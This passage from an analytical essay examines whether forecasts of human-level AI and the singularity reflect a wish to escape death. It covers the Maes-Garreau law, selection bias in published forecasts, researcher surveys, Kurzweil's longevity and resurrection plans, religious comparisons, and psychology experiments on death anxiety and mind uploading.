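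If everyone expected AI just before dying at 80, a 30-year-old would predict it in about 50 years, a 50-year-old in 30 and a 70-year-old in 10. The correlation between age and predicted wait would be close to −1. Real data would be noisier, but the correlation should still be clearly negative. The observed correlation is −0.017, which means age accounts for about 0.03% of the variation in the forecasts. With so few predictions, chance can easily shift a correlation by 0.2 in either direction, so the data rule out a strong link between age and predicted wait but not a weak one.

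Armstrong and Sotala did find some support for a rival theory, that forecasters always predict AI in about twenty years. Just over a third of the predictions put it 16 to 25 years ahead, and 15 predictions whose dates had already passed showed much the same pattern. A date that far ahead is close enough to make the forecaster's work seem relevant, but the forecaster will probably have retired before it can be proved wrong.

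This also helps explain why individual cases can look so convincing. A 55-year-old who expects AI in twenty years will be 75 on the predicted date, whether or not death had anything to do with the forecast. Vinge's thirty-year forecast looks like a perfect example of the law because it ran out in 2023, the year he turned 79, but his friend had told him that thirty years was the usual forecast among AI enthusiasts.

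### When the forecast is about survival

AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* suggests that the law might fail for human-level AI but still hold for uploading or the singularity, which offer a more direct escape from death. Maes had looked at uploading, so forecast dates for human-level AI can't refute her observation. A proper test would need forecast dates for uploading or the defeat of ageing, along with the forecasters' ages.

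Kurzweil's dates for longevity escape velocity fit the law less well than his critics might expect. In 2001, when he was 53, he expected it by 2011. He would have been 63 then, and could have expected to live at least another ten years without it. The latest date that would still have saved him was closer to 2025. Most of his later forecasts have also put it about a decade away, a pattern similar to the twenty-year forecasts for AI. Now that he is 78, almost any date he could call "soon" is also near the end of a normal lifespan, so we can't tell from his recent forecasts whether they reflect a fear of death or ordinary optimism.

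### The spreadsheet error

Another of Armstrong and Sotala's conclusions, that experts' dates looked just like those of non-experts, rested on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, explains that the public spreadsheet had no column identifying experts. One column recorded how each person had arrived at a date, and a possible entry was "expert authority", which seems to have meant that the prediction rested on expert judgement without further argument. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently read this as a label for experts.

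The 62 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala labelled "expert" were those based on unexplained expert judgement, and the 33 they labelled "non-expert" included many by experts who had given reasons. Brooks, Kurzweil, Good and Schmidhuber all appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made an error.

The tests of the Maes-Garreau law are unaffected because they never used that column. The cluster of dates about twenty years ahead also remains, at least for the collection as a whole, but the comparison of experts with non-experts no longer holds. When AI Impacts sorted people by what they actually did, the groups looked different, and Armstrong added a new, similar analysis. In the table, AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most kinds of mental work. The median dates cover only predictions made since 2000, while the percentages seem to include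 earlier ones.

| Group | Median date for human-level AI | Predicted it 10–25 years ahead | Predicted it more than 75 years ahead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AGI researchers | 2033 | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 2051 | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 2030 | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 2101 | 13% | 50% |

The medians for futurists and for everyone else are based on only six predictions each, so a few more could change them a lot. The 18-year gap between AGI researchers and other AI researchers is based on 29 predictions and is somewhat more reliable. A forecaster's occupation seems to be a much better guide to the predicted date than the forecaster's age.

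### How selection works without wishful thinking

People who work on AGI tend to forecast earlier dates than others do. This may be because they know more about it, or because people who expect AGI soon are more likely to choose that career. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that this selection must account for some of the gap, though expertise is hard to rule out. Selection would make the group lean towards early dates even if each member's view were sincere, carefully considered and unaffected by a fear of dying.

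Suppose 1,000 experts predict when human-level AI will arrive, and their dates are spread evenly over the next hundred years. The median prediction is 50 years away. Now suppose only those who expect it within 30 years join the field or write books about it. That leaves 300 people, whose median prediction is 15 years away. Someone who read all their books would conclude that experts expect human-level AI around 2041, although the median for all 1,000 experts is around 2076.

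The filter doesn't have to be that strict. In the next table, everyone who expects AI within 30 years publishes a forecast, along with a varying share of the other 700.

| Share of the other 700 who publish | Published forecasts | Median published wait |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 1,000 | 50 years |
| Half | 650 | 35 years |
| One in ten | 370 | 19 years |
| None | 300 | 15 years |

Selection can also produce the pattern that the Maes-Garreau law describes. If all 1,000 experts are 45 and will live to 80, 350 of them expect AI in their lifetimes. But under the strictest filter, all 300 published forecasts fall within the author's lifetime. A critic who read only the books would find that every author expects to live to see the singularity, even though none of them had thought about dying. If another 1,000 experts with the same spread of opinion made forecasts in twenty years, their published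 median would again be 15 years ahead, so AI would still seem near.

The early dates could still be right. The example assumes that all 1,000 experts are equally well informed. If the 300 know something the others don't, their median is the better estimate.

AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* describes several other reasons early dates get more attention. People tend to write about what they think others don't already believe, and an event ten years away worries readers and publishers more than one a century away. Record-keeping also adds to the bias. An early version of the collection counted Kurzweil's bet with Kapor as a prediction by Kurzweil but not by Kapor, though both were making forecasts.

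These problems should affect surveys less, because people are asked for their forecasts and usually answer anonymously. Comparing surveys with public statements from similar groups therefore gives a rough idea of the size of the bias. In about half of the comparisons AI Impacts made, the survey dates were 7 to 23 years later, and in the rest there was little difference. Overall, it estimated the bias at less than a decade, far smaller than the 35 years in the strictest version of the example.

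### Volunteers and researchers at large

Recent forecasts still differ between people who volunteer predictions and people who are asked for them. In 2025, an open online survey invited anyone interested to predict that year's progress in AI. The median volunteer expected AI to be better than people at every cognitive task by 2030, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*.

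*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the largest survey of AI researchers in general. The 2,778 respondents, surveyed in October 2023, had all recently published in leading AI venues, whether or not they worked on anything like AGI. They gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In a July 2025 reply to AlexChalk (2025), *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, Grace wrote that results from a 2024 round "should be out soon". But *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review published in April 2026, still relied on the 2023 figures.

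The best source of newer forecasts is a standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's forecasts from April and May 2026. The panel's definition of AGI requires a system that outperforms nine out of ten professionals on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in their jobs, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert expected AGI in 2050, and superforecasters, people with excellent records on other forecasting questions, expected it in 2047.

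| Who gave the forecast | When | Median or even-chance date | Years ahead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Published AI researchers | 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| Published AI researchers | 2022 | 2060 | 38 |
| Published AI researchers | 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| Online volunteers | 2025 | 2030 | 5 |
| Expert panel | 2026 | 2050 | 24 |

The panel's date of 2050 applies only if AGI arrives before 2100, and the members' median estimate of that chance was 80%. The overall chance is therefore about 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, which puts the even-chance date somewhere in the late 2050s.

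Part of the twenty-year gap between the volunteers and the panel comes from the definitions. The volunteers' definition was looser because it set no limit on cost, but stricter because it required AI to outperform humans at every cognitive task, compared with the panel's 90%. These differences work in opposite directions, so they are unlikely to explain the whole gap. Selection probably explains much of the rest, though the panel isn't a random sample either.

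The researchers' dates also count against both simple theories about forecasters. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the expected wait fell from 38 years to 24, but it would have stayed the same if AI were always twenty years away. The dates moved thirteen years earlier while the people giving them grew only a year older, which is hard to explain if the dates followed lifespans. The release of ChatGPT between the two surveys seems a much more natural explanation for the change.

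Surveys have a different weakness: small changes in wording can matter more than who answers. Grace and her co-authors asked some of the researchers when all occupations would become fully automatable, which ought to mean nearly the same as machines doing every task better. The even-chance date was 2116, 69 years later than the date for machines doing every task better. The expected wait for machines that can do every task was 17 years when researchers were asked for the year at which the chance reaches 50%, and 34 years when they were asked for the chance within a fixed number of years. That difference is about as large as the gap between AGI researchers and other AI researchers. Respondents who had taken their first degree in Asia also expected such machines significantly sooner than those who had studied in North America, so a survey's median also depends on where its respondents come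 from.

### Who gains from an early date

Company leaders have given some of the earliest dates, and they have an incentive to, because a laboratory that seems two years from AGI can raise money and hire more easily than one that seems thirty years away. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* quotes Amodei, who said in early 2025 that AI would be "better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. Musk had expected AI to be more intelligent than any single person by the end of 2025.

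Investors have a similar interest. The *State of AI Report*, which the venture capitalist Nathan Benaich published in October 2026, ends its list of predictions for the next twelve months with "AGI 2027". The report doesn't define AGI, as Lee (2026) points out in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean article on whether the forecast can be graded. Benaich does grade his predictions every year, and he counted only two of the previous ten as fully correct, so he isn't trying to avoid being checked. But a forecast with no definition gets attention immediately and is very hard to mark as wrong later. Authors also benefit from near dates, since a book about a machine that is nearly here will probably sell better than one about a machine that might be decades away.

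An incentive to exaggerate doesn't show how much anyone has exaggerated. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with what happened over 18 months. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, and AI experts had underestimated it too. Company leaders, who had the most to gain from hype but had also seen the next models before anyone else, had been only slightly too optimistic. What they expected in six months typically took six to 18 months.

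Todd co-founded the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, which encourages people to work on the risks of AI, so he isn't a neutral judge, although he also judged his own forecasts too slow. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* suggests correcting for company leaders' optimism by adding perhaps a few years to their dates. That seems sensible for forecasts about the next model or two, but it is less clear that it works for AGI, because accuracy over 18 months is weak evidence of accuracy over longer periods. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that, in the volunteers' survey, people who expected AGI early predicted the events of 2025 about as well as people who expected it late.

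Many people who expect powerful AI don't want it soon. Among the researchers whom Grace and her co-authors surveyed, between 38% and 51%, depending on the question, saw at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to something as bad as human extinction. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced systems. Wishful thinking can't easily explain forecasts of something the forecasters would like to prevent. But fear can also distort a forecast, and an organisation that raises money to prevent a catastrophe benefits if the catastrophe seems close.

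Critics also have incentives, which mostly favour late dates. Academics and columnists can benefit from a reputation for deflating hype, and investors who have bet against AI shares make money when others lose faith in them. Researchers who lived through the funding collapses of the 1970s and 1980s had good reason to avoid bold dates, because broken promises had badly damaged their field. People whose skills a machine might replace have reason to hope that it is a long way off. Sceptics can also choose dates so distant that they will be proved wrong in their lifetimes only if human-level AI arrives early.

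## What books, interviews and fieldwork show about the hope of escaping death

A forecaster's age is weak evidence of what the forecaster wants. Kurzweil's own statements are better evidence, because he has talked openly about death for decades. "I find death unacceptable," he said in a profile titled *I Robot*. When Brown asked him in *Mavericks of Medicine* what had drawn him to life extension, Kurzweil began with his father. Fredric Kurzweil, a composer and conductor, fell ill when his son was fifteen and died of heart disease seven years later, in 1970.

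### Kurzweil's plans for himself and his father

Kurzweil's main plan is to stay alive until medicine can stop ageing. An interviewer for the American Foundation for the Blind warned listeners that they might hear him taking one of his more than 250 nutritional supplements. Kushner (2009), in *When Humans & Machines Merge*, reported that he took 150 pills a day and had weekly intravenous treatments. Kurzweil later cut the pills to about 100 because he had found forms that the body absorbs more easily.

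The routine makes more sense if his forecast is right. Most people would be glad of five extra years, but someone who is 78 and expects medicine to outpace ageing in 2032 may think that those years decide between dying at 83 and living for centuries. He told Kushner that at 75 he expected to be "biologically 40". He turned 75 in 2023, and nothing suggests that it worked. (He also co-founded a company that sells such supplements, so he has a commercial interest in the idea.)

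Kurzweil has arranged for his body to be frozen if he dies, in the hope that someone can revive him in the 2040s. He told Hochman (2016), in *the Playboy interview*, that he felt "poorly" about the prospect and called it "plan D", because plans A, B and C are all to stay alive. He said that he had written his books partly to shame himself into looking after his health. So he admits that the hope and the forecasts are connected, though this doesn't show that the hope changed the dates he predicts.

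He also wants to bring back his father, Fredric. He has kept 50 boxes of Fredric's letters, music, bills and other papers. In the plan he described to Kushner, tiny robots would collect DNA from the grave, others would extract memories of Fredric from the brains of people who knew him, and an AI would combine everything into a virtual or physical likeness.

In 2024 Kurzweil described a first attempt, in which he and his helpers loaded Fredric's writings into a language model that answered each question with the best reply it could find in them. When he asked about the meaning of life, the answer was "Love". In *Machines of Loving Grace*, a chapter of his book *More Everything Forever* (2025), the science journalist Adam Becker says such answers look like the output of any chatbot. By Kurzweil's account, though, they are Fredric's own words. If so, the program is closer to a searchable archive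 than to a chatbot or a revived person, since it can't produce anything Fredric didn't write.

### A person as a pattern of information

All these plans depend on Kurzweil's view that a person is a pattern of information. He told Kushner that "a person is a mind file" and that people have no backup. If he is right, freezing a brain, scanning it and reconstructing it from records are all ways of saving the file. In his 2024 book he compares the mind to a digital photograph, which looks the same on a floppy disk and a flash drive. The philosopher Sarosiek objects in *Ray Kurzweil's manifesto of technological utopia* (2025) that this treats experience as if it were a picture.

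Another problem with the comparison is that a computer can hold two copies of a photograph. Kurzweil saw this problem. In *The Singularity Is Near* he imagined hearing one morning that he now existed in a more durable form and that nobody needed his old body any more, and he admitted that he might disagree. He therefore emphasises a gradual route, in which machines take over more and more of the brain's work, so there is never a moment with two of him.

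Kurzweil is still pursuing that route. In September 2026 he became an adviser to Subsense, a California company that wants people to inhale nanoparticles that would read and stimulate neurons. A magnetic cap would control the particles. "Ultimately, we want to merge [the smartphone] with the brain," he said at the announcement. *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that the company had a nonfunctional mock-up of the cap and was experimenting on mice.

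His father's case is much harder than his own, because the brain that held the pattern no longer exists. Kurzweil has estimated that a brain holds thousands of trillions of bytes of information. If each of the 50 boxes holds 2,500 pages of 2,000 characters, they contain 250 million bytes in all, and Fredric's DNA would add about 775 million. Together that is about a millionth of Kurzweil's estimate, and the DNA contains none of Fredric's memories. Other people's recollections would help only with how he seemed from the outside.

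Kurzweil concedes that a reconstruction of his father may not be the man he mourns, and that a reconstructed Kurzweil might not be the original either. He thinks reconstructing them would still be worthwhile, since a life that was valuable in the past should be valuable in the future. This is a more modest claim than that the dead person would return.

Sarosiek also argues that an endless life would lose its meaning, because things matter to people only when they can lose them. Kurzweil usually responds to a similar worry, about boredom, by saying that people will expand their minds as well as their lifespans. He could answer Sarosiek more simply by pointing out that people who no longer aged could still die in accidents, so they would still have plenty to lose.

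### Geraci's comparison with apocalyptic texts

Kurzweil's critics often call all this a religion. In *Apocalyptic AI* (2008), Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, tried to show exactly where the resemblance lies by comparing popular science books about robots and AI with early Jewish and Christian writing about the end of the world. His main modern authors were Kurzweil and Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University who described mind uploading in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. Geraci and Robinson list the ancient texts, which include the Book of Revelation, Paul's first letter to the Corinthians, and 2 Baruch and 4 Ezra, two Jewish works written after the Romans destroyed the Temple in Jerusalem.

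Geraci found three elements shared by the ancient and modern writers. Both groups feel alienated in the present world, the ancient writers because hostile powers rule it and the modern ones because their bodies are weak and mortal. They expect a new world, a heavenly kingdom in the older texts and a universe full of machine intelligence in the newer ones. They also expect people to receive new bodies fit to live there.

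Kurzweil's account closely matches the ancient texts on Geraci's three elements, but it differs on others that Geraci leaves out. In those texts, God judges the wicked and rewards believers who have suffered. Kurzweil's account includes no such judgement. He told Hochman that almost everyone can afford technologies by the time they work well.

Similarities between texts also don't show where an idea came from. *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic Ai* (2010), a later article by Geraci, attributes the belief in uploading and transcendent computers to the apocalyptic ideas that pervade Western culture. That may be true, but people who dislike dying could arrive at the same hopes independently. Geraci also interviewed roboticists, AI researchers and devotees of Second Life, an online virtual world, for his book *Apocalyptic AI*. The interviews extend his evidence beyond two famous authors, but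 they can't show how common the hope is among people who build AI.

Geraci, in *Engineering Prophecies*, thinks the parallels make the forecasts less likely to come true, since no apocalyptic vision has come true so far. How much this counts against a forecast depends on whether it belongs with those visions or with Kurzweil's technology predictions, many of which have come true. Human-level AI by 2029 belongs with the technology predictions, because researchers can measure progress towards it. The hope of reviving dead people from records has a much weaker claim to belong there, because nobody has ever done it.

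### Fedorov, Teilhard and the "rapture of the nerds"

The essayist Megan O'Gieblyn draws partly on her own life to suggest how religious ideas might have reached the singularity movement. She left Bible school, lost her faith and became obsessed with transhumanism, the movement to overcome human limits through technology. In an interview for WNYC Studios' *Salvation Through Technology?*, she says she found transhumanism while she was still looking for meaning outside religion.

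She then traced the ideas back through Christian writers in an essay, a version of which is available from the Oxford Martin School. Nikolai Fedorov, a nineteenth-century Russian Orthodox thinker, argued that people should bring about the resurrection themselves, through knowledge and shared work. He thought that sons had a duty to raise their dead fathers. Kurzweil hopes to do the same for his own father, though there is no sign that he got the idea from Fedorov.

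Teilhard, the French Jesuit, proposed in 1949 that machines would form a global network through which human minds could merge, leading to an "Omega Point" at which humanity would join with God. His friend Julian Huxley, a biologist, popularised the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s. O'Gieblyn's history therefore includes a personal connection between Teilhard and the wider transhumanist movement, which Geraci's comparison of texts lacks. The friendship does not connect Teilhard to Kurzweil's calculations about computer prices.

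The best-known joke on the subject, "the rapture of the nerds", makes a similar comparison. Many evangelical Protestants believe in the Rapture, when Christ will take living believers up to heaven without their having to die. People usually trace the joke to the Scottish novelist Ken MacLeod, whose *The Cassini Division* (1998) has the phrase as "the Rapture for nerds". It suits Kurzweil unusually well, because he too expects many people alive today to avoid death. At a conference in 2024, he answered "Absolutely" when someone asked whether anybody in the audience would live for 500 years.

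### Good, Vinge and Kurzweil compared

The joke doesn't apply to everyone who has written about the singularity. The table compares five features that critics regard as religious across three of the texts that shaped the idea.

| Feature | Good (1965) | Vinge (1993) | Kurzweil (2005) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imminent date | Probably before 2000 | 2005–2030 | 2045 |
| End of death | Absent | Mentioned briefly, with doubts about its value | A central promise |
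| Chosen community | Absent | Absent | Partly: "Singularitarians", but anyone can become one |
| New body | Absent | Only links between brains and computers | Nanobots, virtual bodies and uploading |
| Fear of extinction | Present | Present | Present, but he expects new technology to contain the danger |

All three expected the event within about forty years, and all three discussed human extinction. Only Kurzweil promises an end to death, offers his readers new bodies and has a name, Singularitarian, for someone who understands the singularity and has reflected on what it means for their own life. Some of his admirers behaved more religiously than he did. One Facebook group planned to message friends or strangers about the singularity at 20:45 on the first day of every month, believing that greater awareness would bring it sooner.

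Good, by contrast, wrote in his paper that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He saw the machine as a way to save the species and promised nothing to individuals. But in autobiographical notes from 1998, which James Barrat quotes in *Our Final Invention*, Good suspected that "survival" should be replaced by "extinction".

Vinge noticed the resemblance to religion before most of his critics did. In an afterword to his 1986 novel *Marooned in Realtime*, he called it "an ironic accident of the calendar" that people were becoming interested in transcendental events as the year 2000 approached, just when he thought objective evidence pointed to a singularity. Becker quotes the afterword in *Machines of Loving Grace*.

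This comparison has the same weakness as Geraci's, because critics supplied the five features. A list drawn from business forecasting, with a price trend, a target year and a set of expected products, would make Kurzweil look like an industry analyst. The differences between the three columns are more informative than the matches in any one of them.

### Fieldwork among immortalists

Anthropologists have studied people who organise their lives around this hope. Farman Farmaian (2012), in *Secular immortal*, examined American groups that pursue immortality or much longer lives through cryonics, the biology of ageing and AI. He defines "Immortalism" as an active commitment to using technology to overcome the limits of a person's biological life.

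The anthropologist, who now publishes as Abou Farman, continued the work in *On Not Dying*, which combines his ethnography of immortalist communities with a study of other institutions that deal with the end of life. He treats immortality as a secular and scientific idea, and argues that it exposes tensions within secularism. One such tension is that people who don't believe in a soul usually accept that death is final, but still have to explain what a person is. According to Farman's *Transhumanism* (2022), transhumanists answer that the mind is ultimately information. This makes death look like a problem of storing information, which somebody might solve.

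Geraci traces the hope of escaping death to religious ideas that survive in a secular culture, while Farman emphasises what happens when people have given up the afterlife and have only this life to extend. Kurzweil could fit either account. His Jewish parents escaped Nazi-controlled Austria, he went to a Unitarian church as a child, and he now thinks science should update religion's answers.

Russia is a useful comparison, though it doesn't settle the question. Anya Bernstein's *Freeze Die Come to Life* describes Russian immortalists who freeze bodies, hope for mind uploading and lobby the government to fund research on ageing. Bernstein traces Russian cryonics to nineteenth-century technological utopias, whereas other anthropologists had treated cryonics as a peculiarly American interest. Fedorov's Orthodox Christianity supports Geraci's explanation, but seventy years of official atheism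 could equally support Farman's. A country with little history of either Christian apocalyptic belief or Western secularism would be a better test.

For a doctorate in religious studies, Cohen (2021) did fieldwork with People Unlimited, an Arizona group whose members believe they can live forever. The group comes closer to a chosen community than anything in Kurzweil's books. It continued after Charles Paul Brown, one of its founders, died in 2014.

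Fieldwork of this kind can show in detail what committed immortalists believe and do, but not how many AI researchers share their hopes, because anthropologists choose to study places where immortalists gather.

### Gray, Gebru and Torres, and Becker

The harshest critics go further than the scholars, but not on every point. In 2011 the philosopher John Gray reviewed *Transcend*, a health manual by Kurzweil and the doctor Terry Grossman, for The New York Review of Books. He found echoes of Platonism, the Gnostics and Teilhard in Kurzweil's work, but wrote that these affinities "do not invalidate Kurzweil's arguments" by themselves. He also took no position on whether the science would succeed.

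Gray makes three objections that don't depend on the resemblance to religion. The first is that Darwin's theory gives evolution no goal, whereas Kurzweil writes that it moves towards greater intelligence. The second is that a file of brain data leaves out whatever can't be turned into information, so what survives is "a shadow of the person". The third is that any pattern needs something physical to hold it, so people who live on computers would still depend on a society that could collapse through war or climate change. The first objection counts strongly against Kurzweil's claims about the purpose of the universe but hardly at all against his forecasts for AI. The third seems the hardest to answer, and Kurzweil partly accepts it, admitting that software doesn't necessarily last forever.

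In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), Gebru and Torres make the political argument that the pursuit of AGI grew out of seven overlapping movements that descend from twentieth-century eugenics. TESCREAL is an acronym for these movements, which include transhumanism, singularitarianism and effective altruism. Fisher and Severini cite the paper as one of several that accuse Kurzweil's side of religious thinking. The historical link to eugenics is real, since Huxley was both an early transhumanist and a president of the British Eugenics Society. But this history doesn't show what people in these movements believe today, and they disagree about a great deal, including whether anyone should be building AGI. Gebru and Torres also write more about power and inequality than about the fear of death.

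In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Becker writes that believers "keep coming back to" the end of death when they describe how life after the singularity would differ. He thinks a wish for control also motivates them, because in a world that runs entirely on a computer, programmers would understand everything that matters and every political problem would become a technical one. He also thinks it is convenient to call this future inevitable, because then nobody is to blame for it.

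Becker's evidence for the first motive is strong in Kurzweil's case because it comes mostly from Kurzweil's own words. The second motive is Becker's interpretation, and Kurzweil declined to be interviewed for the book. Becker's argument about the technology is weaker. He quoted Brooks's 2024 warning that another "AI winter" might come soon, but over the next two years the field made some of the fastest progress in its history.

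Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist who pioneered virtual reality, told Kushner that the singularity was "a new religion" and that fanatics always expect the end of time in their own lifetimes. The second claim, at least, can be checked, and the forecasts of human-level AI that Armstrong and Sotala collected don't support it.

### What the accused say

Kurzweil has never tried very hard to avoid the comparison with religion. In *The Singularity Is Near* he tells Bill Gates that "we need a new religion", because the main job of the old ones was to make sense of death when nobody could do anything about it. Fisher and Severini report that when a documentary maker asked him whether God exists, he answered "Not yet". But he denies that he was looking for a faith, and says in the same book that he began studying technology trends to time his inventions so that the parts he needed would be ready.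 His career supports this, since a reading machine for the blind was only worth designing if the computers to run it would soon be affordable. Both accounts could be true, because he could have started with the practical question and found that the answer also offered what he wanted most, an escape from death.

Bryan Johnson, an entrepreneur who spends $2 million a year trying to slow his own ageing, goes further. In a newspaper interview, *'Biohacker' Bryan Johnson* (Cleave, 2026), he said he belonged to the same lineage as Jesus, the Buddha and Mohammed because they too had offered people a solution to death. He draws the parallel with religion himself, so critics do not have to infer it.

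Many supporters of life extension would rather compare themselves with doctors. Nobody calls taking medicine for high blood pressure a religion, and a treatment for ageing would prevent the same heart attacks. The neuroscientist Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston, who defends brain preservation, argues in The Doctor's Art episode *Abolishing Death* that accepting death as inevitable is a form of "learned helplessness". The comparison with medicine is a good defence of research on ageing, but it works less well for cryonics, which has never revived anyone, and it doesn't cover Kurzweil's expectation that intelligence will spread through the universe until the universe wakes up.

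Another reply is that many people who expect superintelligence are afraid of it. Good's change of mind is an early example, and many of the AI researchers whom Grace and her colleagues surveyed took the risk of extinction seriously. A wish for comfort can't easily explain this fear. The reply is weaker against Geraci, since ancient apocalyptic writers also expected catastrophe. In *Silicon Valley's Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*, Greg Epstein, a humanist chaplain, counts threats of damnation among the religious features of AI culture. But researchers who fear extinction don't share the ancient writers' confidence that the faithful would be saved in the end.

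## Experiments on death anxiety and wishful belief, and what a motive proves

Kurzweil is open about his wish to escape death, but the wider charge that people believe in the singularity because they fear death raises three questions. Does fear of death make people favour technologies meant to defeat it? Does wanting something make people think it more likely? If both are true, is the forecast any less likely to come true? Psychologists have run experiments on the first two questions, and the third is a matter of logic.

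Wanting an outcome is easy to confuse with expecting it. Most people who dread cancer support research on a cure, but few of them expect one next year. *Aging-related fears and their associations with ideal life expectancy* cites a study in which people with a strong fear of death wanted to live longer than they expected to, so their fear evidently hadn't raised their expectations to match their wishes.

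### Terror management theory

Most experiments on the fear of death come from terror management theory, which Solomon, Greenberg and Pyszczynski set out in *Tales from the Crypt*. They started from the anthropologist Ernest Becker's idea that people know they will die and use culture to make the knowledge bearable. In their view, people keep calm by sharing a picture of the world as stable and meaningful and living up to its standards. In return they get a promise of safety and a way to outlast death, either literal, such as heaven, or symbolic, such as a nation or family that will carry on.

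The usual test, called mortality salience, reminds people of their own death before measuring their attitudes. Participants write down what they feel when they think about dying and what they expect to happen to their bodies. A control group answers the same questions about something else, such as watching television or dental pain. Everyone then spends a few minutes on an unrelated task, because the theory predicts that people first push thoughts of death away and only later defend their view of the world.

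Finally, the experimenters measure the defence. *Not so terrifying after all?* (Treger, Benau and Timko, 2023) describes two standard measures. One is how much American participants like the writer of an essay criticising the United States. The other is how high they would set bail for an imaginary prostitute, on the theory that prostitution offends conventional American values.

### Support for life extension

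If the theory is right, a medical escape from death should appeal most to people who don't expect a religious one. Pyszczynski, Greenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Mortality salience, religiosity, and indefinite life extension*, tested this by measuring support for treatments that would let people live indefinitely. Among participants who were not very religious, a reminder of death increased support for the treatments and reduced belief in an afterlife.

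This is probably the closest any experiment has come to testing the critics' charge, but it measured whether people supported life extension, not when they expected it to arrive. Reading an essay that argued indefinite life extension was plausible also raised support for it among less religious participants. People may therefore come to want a technology because they have been convinced it is possible, so a strong hope among believers doesn't show that the hope came before the belief.

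Atheists are a useful group to study because they don't believe in an afterlife that could comfort them. In an earlier experiment, the psychologist Kenneth Vail found that reminders of death did not make them more religious, and Reason's *When Confronting Death Do Atheists Think of God?* suggested in the rest of its headline that they might think of Ray Kurzweil instead. Vail, Soenke and colleagues (2020) later tested a similar idea in *Natural but not supernatural literal immortality affirmation*. They presented 360 atheists with the idea of either an afterlife or medical life extension, reminded some of them of death, and then gave them a chance to defend their secular outlook. The reminder made atheists more defensive if they had been thinking about an afterlife, but not if they had been thinking about life extension.

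That is what one would expect if the prospect of a medical escape comforts atheists as heaven comforts believers. Other results for non-believers are mixed. In-Mind's *Death and deities* lists one experiment in which a reminder of death made them even less religious and two in which it had no effect on their religiosity.

A more direct test of comfort is whether reading about life extension makes people think less about death. In *Afterlife Beliefs, Life Extension and Gender*, Lifshin, Greenberg and colleagues (2024) reminded 110 American students of death and then gave each an article about life extension, the survival of the soul or teleportation. The students next completed 20 word fragments, six of which could become either a neutral word or a word related to death. For example, COFF_ _ could become COFFEE or COFFIN.

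Men produced an average of 1.58 death words after reading about life extension, 2.13 after teleportation and 2.65 after the afterlife. In their abstract, Lifshin and colleagues describe the life-extension result as a significant reduction compared with the control condition. But the control article was the one about teleportation, and a difference as large as the one between it and the life-extension article would occur by chance alone about a fifth of the time. Only the difference between the life-extension and afterlife articles was statistically significant. The study included only 34 men, or about eleven for each article. Women showed no significant differences, and the effect of the articles did not depend on how religious the students were, although religiosity had been crucial in the 2017 experiment.

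Men support life extension more than women do, as Lifshin, Helm and colleagues found in four studies of about 5,000 students (*Women Want the Heavens, Men Want the Earth*). This is partly because women are more religious and men are more invested in science. So the enthusiasm for uploading that Maes noticed among her male colleagues doesn't necessarily mean they were unusually afraid of dying.

### Approval of mind uploading

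The best-known research on attitudes to mind uploading comes from Finland. In *What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology?*, Laakasuo, Drosinou and colleagues asked 952 people across four studies to judge a scientist who uploads his mind. In their story, adapted from Moravec, tiny machines replace the scientist's neurons one by one, his body collapses, and he wakes up inside a computer.

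In one of the studies, 221 visitors to a public library answered questions about their fear of death and then rated their approval of the scientist, both on seven-point scales. Each extra point of fear was associated with 0.15 points more approval. On that estimate, someone with the greatest possible fear would approve of him about 0.9 points more than someone with the least.

This is fairly weak evidence. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.01 to 0.29, barely excluding zero. When Laakasuo and colleagues allowed for how easily people felt sexual disgust, the estimate fell to 0.11 and the interval included zero. They also started without specific hypotheses and tested many variables. By their own calculation, testing 12 variables gives a 46% chance of at least one false positive, and they dismissed several other results as false positives when a later study didn't reproduce them. They never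 checked the fear of death result in the same way, because they left that variable out of the last and largest study.

Interest in science fiction was a more dependable predictor of approval. The link appeared in all four studies, and in the library study its effect was about twice that of fear. Sexual disgust kept predicting disapproval in later work, but Laakasuo said in PsyPost's *The dark personality trait known as Machiavellianism predicts support for mind upload* that the team could not explain why.

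Laakasuo and colleagues also concluded that people see uploading as a way to extend life and not as a kind of suicide, because participants who condemned suicide were more approving of uploading. But they say that a high score on their questionnaire means *approval* of suicide. If that description is right, participants who approved of suicide were more approving of uploading, which is evidence against the conclusion.

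*Would you exchange your soul for immortality?* (2023), a survey of 1,007 people who read a similar story, fits the idea that uploading competes with older kinds of immortality. Average approval was 4.6 out of 7 among people who expected no afterlife, 4.2 among those who were unsure and 3.9 among believers. People who felt that their lives mattered in the grand scheme of things also approved less, though this feeling accounted for under 4% of the variation in approval. Participants in all these studies judged whether the scientist had acted morally, but were not asked whether uploading would ever work.

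### The failure of Many Labs 4

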